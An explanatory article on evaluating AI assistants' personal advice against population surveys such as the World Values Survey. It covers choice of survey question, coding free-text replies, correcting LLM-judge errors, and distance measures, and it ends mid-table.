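# Using population surveys as ground truth for evaluating AI everyday advice

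## What does it mean to grade AI advice against a survey?

Everyday advice is an AI assistant's answer to a personal question with no agreed correct answer, such as whether to lend a brother money, how to turn down a wedding invitation or whether to leave a steady job. A survey benchmark grades this advice by measuring how much it differs from the answers of a surveyed population, usually the adults of one country.

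Many people ask AI for this kind of advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and estimated that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. The count included people asking what they specifically should do in their own lives and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some of the health and finance questions presumably have correct answers, so 6% probably overestimates the share seeking everyday advice in the sense used here. Anthropic's researchers also wrote that it remains an open question what good AI guidance is or how to measure it.

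Everyday advice is hard to grade because it has no answer key. An arithmetic test comes with the correct answers, and a programming test can run the code to check it, but two sensible advisers can hear the same story about the brother and the loan and recommend opposite things. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made this point about subjective questions in general, and added that a model can't avoid the problem by declining to answer, since a refusal also conveys an opinion. If a test's designers wrote the key themselves, the test would measure agreement with them. Surveys offered an alternative because experts choose the topics and refine the wording, the answers come with information about who gave them, and the multiple-choice format is easy to use in a prompt.

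### The procedure, with an invented example

This example and its figures are invented. An eldest child receives a job offer abroad while their ageing parents need regular support. In a survey, researchers describe the situation to 1,000 adults in one country and ask what the eldest child should do. 55% say to stay, 30% say to go and send money, and 15% say to go and let the siblings cope.

Real tests use similar dilemmas. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three commercial models. One dilemma concerns an eldest child with an opportunity in another country, struggling parents and a community that calls staying a duty.

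A complete test has seven steps.

1. Choose the target population, meaning the people whose views the survey should represent. Here it is the adults of one country. It could as well be adults under 30, or only those who use AI assistants, and the key might come out differently.
2. Write the question. Respondents need a situation concrete enough to judge and a fixed set of answers to pick from.
3. Draw a sample. Nobody can ask every adult, so 1,000 people stand in for millions.
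4. Estimate the population's answers. The analyst gives each respondent a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and sums the weights of those who chose each option. If the sample has too few old people, each old respondent gets a larger weight. In the invented survey everyone counts equally, so the shares are plain counts.
5. Collect the model's advice. The tester writes the dilemma as a user would, in the first person, ends it with "What should I do?" and records the reply. Replies can vary from run to run, so a tester may repeat the prompt many times.
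6. Code the advice. A reply may run to several paragraphs and hedge in all of them. A human reader, or an LLM judge (a second language model that reads the text and assigns it a category), decides which of the three options it recommends.
7. Compute a distance between the survey's shares and the model's.

Several distances are in use. A simple one, the total variation distance, takes the gap between the two shares for each option, ignores the sign, adds the gaps up and halves the sum:

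d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of respondents who chose option i and qᵢ is the share of the model's replies that recommend it. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no overlap at all. Suppose a model recommends going and sending money on every run. Its distance from the survey is ½ × (0.55 + 0.70 + 0.15) = 0.70. A model that recommends staying on every run, which is the most popular answer, scores ½ × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.45. That is better but still a long way from zero, because the respondents disagree among themselves and the model never varies.

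Few tests carry out all seven steps. The most common shortcut is to borrow an existing survey. Jeripity Venkata paired each dilemma, including the one about the eldest child, with an item from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in dozens of countries. Two LLM judges rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The standard was the country's average on the borrowed item, rescaled to the same range. The score is the signed difference between the rating and that average, so it shows both the direction and the size of the gap. This method saves the cost of a new survey. But the respondents never answered the dilemma itself, so the score's validity depends on how closely the borrowed item relates to it.

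### Where the method came from

The approach grew out of earlier work on opinions. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They gave each question to nine language models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

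Their distance measure takes the order of the options into account, so if the public answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is penalised less than one that answers "not at all". By this measure, most of the models were about as far from the general public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The researchers called their dataset a probe rather than a benchmark and warned developers against optimising for it, because a model that exactly reproduced a population's views would also reproduce its prejudices.

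*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to multiple countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. For each question, Durmus and colleagues compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of respondents in each country who chose it. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues pooled the answers within each country, acknowledged that this hides disagreement within countries, and declined to say how closely a model should match anyone's opinions.

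Within about a year, a method that began as a way to describe models had become a standard for them to meet. The idea of "national alignment" appeared in *KorNAT*, a test for South Korea, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) held that a well-aligned model should reflect the nation's general opinions. Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models*, built a test for China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and complained that questionnaires supply too little data and miss how values change.

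### Opinion, prediction and advice

People can ask a model about the eldest child's dilemma in three ways. A tester can ask, "Should an eldest child turn down a job abroad to care for ageing parents?", and the model states an opinion. The tester can ask what adults in a given country would say, and the model makes a prediction. Or a user can write, "I have a job offer in another country and my parents need me. What should I do?", and the model gives advice. Only the third is everyday advice, but most of the available data come from the first two.

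OpinionQA, in its basic form, collects a model's opinions. GlobalOpinionQA also collects predictions, since one of its prompts asks how someone from a named country would respond. Opinions and predictions can differ widely. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians had chosen that option. Neither of the model's figures shows what it would tell a young woman in Kazan who asks whether to move in with her boyfriend.

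In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models estimate the average rating that people in each of 90 societies gave to 150 everyday scenarios, such as a particular behaviour in a particular place. This task is purely prediction, so each estimate can be right or wrong like any other factual claim.

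*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of the task matters. Four models answered 101 World Values Survey questions under several framings, including one that mentioned the user's country, one that told the model to answer as a person from that country, and one that asked it to predict such a person's answer. The study measured how far each framing moved the model's answers towards the real survey answers, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. For GPT-5.4, the movement was 0.007 when the prompt named the user's country, 0.031 for role-play and 0.073 for prediction. Prediction also moved answers the most for two of the other models, while the framings made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mentioning the user's country had little effect on most of the models. It is the closest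 of these framings to real use, but the model was still answering a survey question rather than giving advice.

A model can predict a group's survey answers by estimating the percentage who would choose each option, or by answering as a member of the group would. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that these two methods gave different top answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. A model may therefore describe a country's views fairly well but give a different answer when responding as someone who lives there.

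Evidence on the step from opinion to advice is thinner, and most of it suggests caution. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, some of them after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5. When researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 in all 20 queries. In the chats where it suggested a sum, the average was about £37, almost exactly what human advisers suggested. The model also gave the full £97 when the direct query cast it as an adviser, so the conversation with a real person seems to have changed its answer, an effect that a benchmark collecting one reply to one prompt would miss. This result covers only one decision and one model.

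A model's score also depends on the answer format. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 9,261 situations with a documented local custom, such as setting a wrapped present aside in Indonesia to open later. When told only the country, the models picked the customary behaviour from two options in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases. When they wrote their own advice, it matched the custom in 58.2% to 74.5% of cases. Some of the gap arises because guessing between two options is right half the time, but a multiple-choice score is still a poor substitute for a score on written advice.

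*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with the actions they chose in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. The correlation between the values in the two was only 0.32. The same comparison on 47 Americans gave 0.41, which is hardly better. The human figure is perhaps more troubling for a survey benchmark, because if people's statements about their values are a weak guide to what they would choose in a dilemma, an answer key made from such statements may be a weak guide to what they would want an adviser to say.

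### What "ground truth" can mean

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that a test treats as correct. Researchers who work with surveys also use the term. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how to recover a population's opinions from a language model, applies it to the recorded answers of known demographic groups. The term fits when the task is prediction. If 55% of the invented respondents say stay and a model forecasts 80%, the model is off by 25 points, regardless of anyone's values. The survey shows how these people answered this question and, within some margin of error, how the rest of the country would have answered it.

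Advice is different because a model that tells the eldest child to go and send money makes no claim about the 55%, so the 55% cannot be used to show that it was mistaken. To call the advice wrong on the basis of the survey, one must also assume that an assistant should recommend what most people in the country would. Whether it should is an ethical question that counting answers cannot settle. The respondents also judged a case only a few lines long. The person asking the model may have parents who want them to take the job, or a sister next door who is glad to help, and those facts could change what any sensible adviser would say.

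Both meanings can appear in a single study. Jeripity Venkata calls the World Values Survey ground truth for the ten dilemmas and also lists as a limitation that the audit does not measure what users from a given culture want.

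## Which question should the survey ask?

Researchers could ask people at least five things about the eldest child's dilemma: what their own values are, what they would do, what people nearby approve of, what they would tell a friend, and what users want from an assistant. The anchor item is the question whose answers become the standard for grading a piece of advice, and changing it can change which model looks best.

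One invented respondent, a nurse of 34 with two younger brothers, might answer all five questions differently.

| What the survey elicits | Possible wording | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her own values | Should adult children be free to put their own lives first? | Yes, which favours going and letting the siblings cope |
| Her own conduct | What would you do in this situation? | Go and send money |
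| Local approval | What would most people around you approve of? | Staying |
| Advice to a friend | What would you tell a friend in this situation? | Go for a year, then decide again |
| Expected AI advice | What should an AI assistant tell someone in this situation? | Set out the options without choosing one |

Her answers are consistent. She thinks people should be free to lead their own lives, but she knows she would feel guilty and send money home. She expects her aunts and neighbours would want her to stay, though she may be wrong because she is reporting on other people. She would be careful when advising a friend, who has to live with the result, so she would suggest a trial year. She doubts that software knows enough about anyone's family to pick an option.

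The three options in the invented survey don't include two of her answers. If researchers asked her the last two questions with only those options, she would have to choose an answer she doesn't believe or skip the question.

The choice of question also affects the scores, and it can reverse the ranking of two models. The invented survey asked what the eldest child should do, so the respondents applied their own values to a stranger's case, and 55% said to stay. Suppose the same people are also asked what they would do themselves, and 35% would stay, 50% would go and send money, and 15% would leave it to the siblings. A model that always recommends going and sending money is 0.70 away from the first set of answers but 0.50 away from the second. A model that always recommends staying is 0.45 away from the first set and 0.65 away from the second.

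Now suppose the researchers ask what an AI should say and add a fourth option, in which the AI sets out the choices without recommending one. Respondents split 30% for staying, 20% for going and sending money, 10% for leaving it to the siblings and 40% for the new option. The model that always recommends staying is 0.70 away from these answers, the one that always recommends going and sending money is 0.80 away, and a model that never recommends anything is closest, at 0.60. The original three-option survey had no category for that model's replies.

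### What the general values surveys offer

Borrowed anchor items usually come from the World Values Survey. The European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*, lists seven completed waves since 1981, with a common questionnaire, in over 90 countries. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports 120 countries and over 450,000 respondents. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the eighth began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page.

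National samples are small compared with those totals. The European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) requires at least 1,200 adults for each project's half of the sample in countries where the two projects share fieldwork. South Africa's team used a sample about three times the usual size to bring the margin of error below two percentage points, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. The eighth wave's core questionnaire has over 200 questions.

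The European Social Survey covers fewer countries but is repeated more often, about every two years since 2002. Some questions stay the same from round to round and others rotate. The eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, includes 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel, an average of about 1,670 per country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used that round to compare ten language models with European respondents.

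Many questions in both surveys have respondents rate their agreement with a general statement. One item in the European survey reads "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn", and respondents answer on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) illustrates its method with a World Values Survey item stating that having children is a duty towards society. The European survey also has 21 short portraits of imaginary people who each care about something, such as safety or success, and respondents judge how much each person is like them.

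Test designers who reuse such items get data that they could rarely afford to collect. The Policy Institute at King's and its partners received a £1 million grant to run the 2026 wave of the World Values Survey in the United Kingdom alone, using random probability sampling. The European survey publishes weights that correct for differences between people who took part and people who didn't. Both surveys repeat their questions over time, so a tester can check whether a country's views have changed since the last round.

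However, the items cover only the respondent's own values and opinions, the first row of the table, and not advice. The tester has to guess at the other four rows. A respondent may strongly agree that children should learn obedience and still tell a 40-year-old eldest child to take the job. Guessing even the second row is risky, since Huang and colleagues found only a modest correlation between people's stated values and their choices in dilemmas.

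Wightman and colleagues add two objections specific to the World Values Survey. Part of the seventh wave's fieldwork took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and current models have probably been trained on the survey's questions and published results because it is old and widely discussed. Memorised results would probably inflate a model's accuracy in predicting a country's answers more than they would change its advice, since a user's message about their parents looks nothing like a survey item.

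The Global Study of Everyday Norms is a better source for local approval. Its respondents rate how appropriate particular behaviours are in particular situations. None of these surveys covers the last two rows of the table.

### Surveys that ask about AI directly

A few research teams have asked the public how AI should behave. Respondents give an elicited expectation when they say what an adviser or an AI should recommend in a described situation. Most questions so far have been more general.

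Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Both samples came from online panels, with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation in the United States and for age, gender and region in Germany. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The criteria were accurate and reliable results, measures against illegal or harmful content, efforts to reduce bias, and an aim to "highlight and encourage positive societal values".

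| Criterion | United States, mean | Germany, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

The study's abstract describes American support as consistently greater for all four criteria, but the regression, which adjusts for AI use, politics, gender and other characteristics, shows no significant difference on promoting social values. Americans rated accuracy 0.82 points higher than Germans did, bias reduction 0.65 points higher and safety 0.26 points higher. Germans who used AI more gave all four criteria higher ratings, whereas heavy and light users in the United States differed much less. In Germany, 26.8% of respondents never used AI, compared with 10.8% in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the gap between the countries may shrink as more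 people use the technology, so these expectations may soon change.

Promoting social values is the criterion closest to everyday advice, and it received the lowest rating of the four in both countries. This might be a reason for caution about training an assistant on a nation's values, but the item doesn't specify whose values the AI would promote. A respondent could also reject lecturing in general and still want a direct answer about their parents. Accuracy, which Americans rated highest, is little help with the question about the eldest child, because that question has no accurate answer.

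*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey, which Google researchers ran online between September 2024 and January 2025. They asked 5,629 people in 13 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, what culture meant to them, which parts of their identity mattered most to it, and whether AI tools should never represent some aspects of it. Religion or tradition was the top identity, with 48% of respondents placing it in their top three. The share who wanted some aspect of their culture kept out of AI altogether ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, and between 21% and 36% in each country were not sure. Asked for examples, a Nigerian respondent wrote "prayers", and a German respondent wanted no pictures of people at all because there were so many fakes.

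Wightman and colleagues cite this work as a survey of what people expect of language models' values and cultural representativeness. Its questions are mostly about cultural representativeness, specifically the depiction of artefacts, rituals and history, and respondents did not have to say what an AI should tell a person with a problem. One item, about what an AI should do when it is unsure how to depict something, would adapt well to advice. The choices were to add a disclaimer, to offer several versions and let the user pick, to decline, or something else. An advice survey needs a similar list that includes replies that stop short of a recommendation.

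The country figures may not reflect each country's population. Van Liemt and colleagues weighted the data and describe the sample as nationally representative, but Cameroon contributed only 56 people. In the table of participants, every Nigerian is under 35 and 55% of the Americans are between 18 and 24. Weighting cannot recover the views of Nigerians aged 35 and over if the sample includes none.

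*Perceived (Mis)alignment in generative Artificial Intelligence Varies Across Cultures* compares how far 6,362 respondents in six countries feel that generative AI is out of line with human values. Their responses rate existing systems but don't show developers what those systems should have said. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) reports preliminary evidence from two surveys that people draw on their culture's idea of the self when they imagine an ideal AI. PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies, comes closer to judgements of actual answers, as does OpenAI's public input survey on how its models should behave.

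### Do people hold an AI adviser to a different standard?

If people wanted the same advice from an AI as from a friend, researchers could ask about friends and skip the question about AI, which many respondents may never have considered. Experiments partly test whether people want the same advice from both by showing participants identical advice and varying only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or a machine.

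*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total, and the first two used this design. Utilitarian advice means advice to do the most good overall, even at the expense of a rule or a personal tie. Many of the dilemmas were about killing one person to save several, but the second study, with 1,030 people in the UK, included one that resembles the eldest child's. In it, an engineer called Janet has planned a week of volunteer house-building, but her mother is lonely and stuck at home after an operation. One adviser told Janet that rebuilding houses would make more people happy, while another told her that people have special duties to those close to them.

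Participants mostly took the mother's side. Across this dilemma and a similar one about a charitable donation, 66.9% leaned towards the person close at hand and 21.9% towards the greater good. They trusted advisers who agreed with them, and once the analysis accounted for that agreement, whether the advice was utilitarian made no significant difference. The AI label still made a difference, with participants trusting the AI less than a human who gave the same advice, being less willing to consult it again, and placing more blame on anyone who followed it. Even when participants agreed with the advice, they were less confident of agreeing with the adviser next time if it was an AI.

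For family dilemmas like these, people seem to favour much the same content from both advisers but give the AI less credit for it. That supports using a question about advice to a friend as a rough substitute for one about advice from an AI, at least when the choice is between two definite recommendations. No adviser in the experiment declined to choose, so it can't show whether people like the nurse in the example would want an AI to withhold a recommendation that a friend would give.

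The study also shows that the word "expect" is ambiguous. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, so they predicted it would be utilitarian, but they didn't want it to be. A survey that asks "What would you expect an AI to say?" may collect predictions of how AIs behave, and a benchmark built on them would reward models for matching a stereotype. Asking "What should an AI say?" is safer.

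The role that researchers give the AI also matters. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans when its job was to uphold rules already set by others. Participants thought a machine was less likely to have ulterior motives. An eldest child asking for advice has no such rules, so the distrust that Myers and Everett measured is probably the better guide to everyday advice. Still, respondents may answer the same question about "an AI" differently depending on whether they picture an impartial referee or a counsellor.

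Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do with advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used ordinary conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the 189 participants in the first study were told that a philosopher with a PhD had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI when the advice was altruistic, and as more reliable overall, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the advice swayed their judgements.

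In the second study, 490 people first chatted with an AI that the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. Then they read a piece of advice on a dilemma they had already judged. They changed their answers by 18.5 points out of 100 on average, and which version they had chatted with had no significant effect on the size of the change.

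Approval and influence also diverged between altruistic and selfish advice. In the first study, participants rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and selfish advice at 39. In the second, selfish advice shifted people's answers by 22 points and altruistic advice by 15. A survey of what people consider good advice would favour the altruistic replies, while a measure of persuasion might favour the selfish ones. The survey seems the better choice for an answer key, because people can be swayed by advice without endorsing it.

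### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

All the questions so far treat advice as a choice between options, but advice usually comes with reasons. A model could tell the eldest child to stay because the parents need help or because leaving would look bad to a future employer, and either reply would match the 55% who said to stay.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tried to separate the decision an adviser recommends from the reasons it gives. Their 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a 21-item questionnaire of portraits like those in the European Social Survey. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with two options and two competing values. The researchers treated the option linked to a participant's higher-scoring value as the decision that the participant's values favoured. Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma.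 One recommended the favoured decision for reasons based on the higher-scoring value, another recommended the same decision for reasons based on the competing value, and the third used the higher-scoring value to argue for the opposite decision.

In one dilemma, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For a participant who values caring for others above achievement, the adviser with matching reasons and a matching decision said to go to the party because being there shows care. The adviser with only a matching decision said to go because it would strengthen the user's reputation. The adviser with only matching reasons said to stay home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

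When participants were asked which adviser they would consult, 40% of their choices went to the one who shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision. The adviser who matched them on both got 31%, and the one who matched only their decision got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued in terms they already accept.

That reading is plausible, but some of the people who picked the supposedly contrary adviser may have agreed with its recommendation. Park and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would decide. They inferred each participant's "favoured" decision from a general questionnaire, and they acknowledge that it may differ from the participant's real choice. The cleanest test of whether reasons matter compares the two advisers who made the same recommendation. The one with matching reasons did only 1.9 percentage points better,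 a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The study had no adviser whose decision and reasons both failed to match, so it can't show whether the contrary recommendation would have been just as popular without the matching reasons.

Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing the advisers' replies. The tasks involved consulting an adviser, letting it draft a message for them to check, or letting it act for them, and participants could refuse all three advisers. Preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the adviser with only matching reasons towards the fully matching one, so a matching decision seems to matter more when people consider relying on an adviser than when they read its advice. However, no adviser had a reliable lead on these tasks. The level of control made a larger difference. Participants refused every adviser in 12% of the choices about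 consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. All these choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks used different situations from the consulting and acting tasks.

The most useful lesson for a survey benchmark may be that people's stated values can fail to predict which advice they will like. Park and colleagues used a respectable values questionnaire to infer which decision each person should favour, but the most popular of the three advisers recommended the opposite. A benchmark that derives its answer key from a values survey makes the same inference for a whole country.

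### Matching the question to the purpose

A survey used to compare a model's stated opinions with a population's should ask about people's own values, and the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey are among the best for this. They also suit tests of how well a model predicts people's answers, provided that it is predicting answers to those same questions and hasn't memorised the answers.

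Questions about what respondents would do themselves belong in tests of forecasting or simulation, such as predicting how many eldest children would emigrate if they could. The answers are a doubtful standard for judging advice, because people often do things they wouldn't recommend. For example, many smokers tell their friends not to start.

Local approval is the natural standard for advice on manners, where the user mainly wants to avoid giving offence. Evaluators can also use approval surveys to check whether a model warns people about the reactions they will face. For example, an eldest child who wants to leave home may want to know that the neighbours will disapprove, and still want advice on how to leave. A model that gives this warning passes the check, even if its recommendation goes against the majority.

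Asking respondents what they would tell a friend makes ordinary human advice the standard. This question suits comparing an assistant with the people users might otherwise have consulted, and respondents can answer it from experience even if they have never used a chatbot.

To claim that an assistant advises people the way a population wants, a developer has to ask that population what an AI should say. A values survey cannot replace that question, and the surveys by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch and by van Liemt and colleagues were too general to answer it for a personal dilemma. For the eldest child, researchers would need to describe the situation, make clear that the AI is acting as an adviser, and offer replies such as "ask about the siblings first" and "set out the options" alongside the three recommendations. They could then ask which reasons the AI should give, so that a tester could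 distinguish a model that recommends staying for the parents' sake from one that recommends staying for the sake of a career.

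## How is written advice turned into a score?

Suppose a tester has collected a few hundred replies to the eldest child's dilemma. The replies are paragraphs of advice, while the survey results are percentages. To compare them, the tester has to assign each reply to one of the survey's options, then choose a measure for comparing the model's shares with the survey's. Either decision can change which model scores higher.

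### Coding the replies

Many testers avoid coding by making the model choose from a list. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave survey-style questions to language models, and in 22 of them the model had to pick an option or give a number. Forced-choice answers are easy to score and need no interpretation, but the format can produce preferences that the model wouldn't otherwise express. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to weigh lives saved in one country against lives saved in another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

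*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, reports that the developers of an earlier test spot-checked six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found five of them balanced between the two options. A forced-choice test would have recorded a preference in all six. The sample is tiny, but forced-choice tests may also record a preference where a model's written advice would be balanced.

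Free text must be coded before it can be scored. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a two-step method in which a model first answers in its own words, and a second prompt is then used to check whether the answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the listed options. This rule is strict enough that a reply such as "go for a year, but come back if your father gets worse" would probably fail.

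Before trusting any coder, human or machine, a tester should check how often two coders agree on the same replies. Raw agreement is misleading because coders who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is the share of replies on which the coders agree and Aₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders each assign 55% of replies to staying, 30% to going and sending money, and 15% to leaving it to the siblings, chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415. If they actually agree on 80% of replies, κ is 0.385 / 0.585, or about 0.66.

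In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected three human annotations for each of 200 free-text replies. Each annotation marked which of ten basic values the reply expressed. Agreement was only moderate, at about 0.4 on Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for three or more coders. Automatic scorers also differed, with one finding no value in nearly half the replies and four others finding at least one in over 96% of them. Coders of everyday advice should agree more often, because it is easier to tell whether a reply recommends staying than whether it expresses security or benevolence. Low agreement is a greater concern for tests that rate advice on a broad scale, such as collectivist to individualist.

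The hardest replies to code are those that set out the options and leave the choice to the user. Suppose a model recommends staying in 40% of its replies and sets out the options in the other 60%. The table shows three ways to handle that 60% and the total variation distance from the invented survey that each one produces.

| Treatment of replies that don't choose | Replies counted as "stay" | Total variation distance |
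|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100% | 0.45 |
| Spread them evenly over the three options | 60% | 0.10 |
| Give them their own category | 40% | 0.60 |

The same replies can produce a good score or a terrible one, depending on how the scorer counts those that don't choose any of the survey's answers. Leaving them out hides the model's most common behaviour, and dividing them evenly among the answers gives the model credit for advice it never gave. Counting them as a separate category describes them most accurately, provided the survey also offered that category.

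### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose a model recommends staying in 90% of its replies, and an LLM judge labels replies correctly 85% of the time, whether or not they recommend staying. The judge correctly labels 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of all replies as "stay" and wrongly labels another 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% as "stay", so the measured rate is 78%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. If t is the true rate, a is the judge's accuracy on replies that recommend staying and b is its accuracy on the rest, the expected measured rate is

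m = a·t + (1 − b)(1 − t)

If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of advice, its errors pull the measured rate towards 50%. A model that recommends staying only 10% of the time would be measured at 22%, so the 80-point difference between the two models shrinks to 56 points. These errors can also make a one-sided model look closer to a divided population than it is. In the invented survey, 55% said to stay, so the model with a true rate of 90% is 35 points too high, but the judge's labels make it look only 23 points too high.

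A tester who knows a and b can reverse the distortion:

t = (m + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here that gives (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.90. In practice, the tester has to estimate a and b from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both humans and the judge have coded. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, it takes about 200 such replies to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points.

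*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction works poorly when the judge is weak because the denominator approaches zero. If the judge is right only 60% of the time on each side, the denominator is 0.20, and a two-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Reusing one calibration set for several models also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them, which is doubtful if one model opens with its recommendation and another gives it in the fifth paragraph. The procedure also treats the human codes as correct, which is hard to defend where human coders often disagree.

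### The main measures

In the formulas below, pᵢ is again the respondents' share for option i, and qᵢ is the model's share. A test with many questions averages the results across questions.

Majority match counts the replies that recommend the most popular option:

M = q_top

Expected agreement is the chance that a randomly drawn reply matches the answer of a randomly drawn respondent:

E = Σ pᵢqᵢ

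Total variation distance, the ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| of the first section, treats all options as equally different from each other. Wasserstein distance is for options with an order, and it counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other:

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Here Pₖ is the share of respondents in the first k options, Qₖ is the share of replies in those options, and the sum runs over every k except the last. Santurkar and colleagues divided this distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher score means closer opinions.

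Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory and measures how badly the model's shares would serve as a forecast of the respondents' answers:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is infinite if the model never recommends an option that some respondents chose. Testers can avoid this by giving every option a small minimum share, but the size of that minimum affects the score. For a model that always recommends "stay", a minimum of 1% gives a divergence of 1.11, and a minimum of 0.1% gives 2.13. Swapping the model and the survey in the formula also changes the result.

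The Likert distance score puts the options on a numerical scale and subtracts the respondents' average from the model's:

L = (model's average rating) − (respondents' average rating)

The ten-country audit by Jeripity Venkata used a score of this kind. If staying counts as 1, going and sending money as 3, and leaving it to the siblings as 5, the invented respondents average 2.2. Some studies rescale the ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and use the mean squared difference.

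Correlation across countries needs more than one survey. If x_c is the survey result in country c and y_c is the model's result for users there,

r = Σ(x_c − x̄)(y_c − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_c − x̄)² · Σ(y_c − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the countries. Suppose 55%, 40% and 25% of respondents in three countries say to stay, and a model recommends staying 90%, 75% and 60% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is 35 points too high everywhere. If a model gives the same advice in every country, the correlation is undefined.

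The next table applies the single-country measures to three models. One always recommends staying, one always recommends going and sending money, and one reproduces the 55/30/15 split over many runs. For Wasserstein distance, the options are ordered from most to least support for the parents.

| Measure | Always "stay" | Always "go and send money" | Reproduces the split |
|---|---|---|---|
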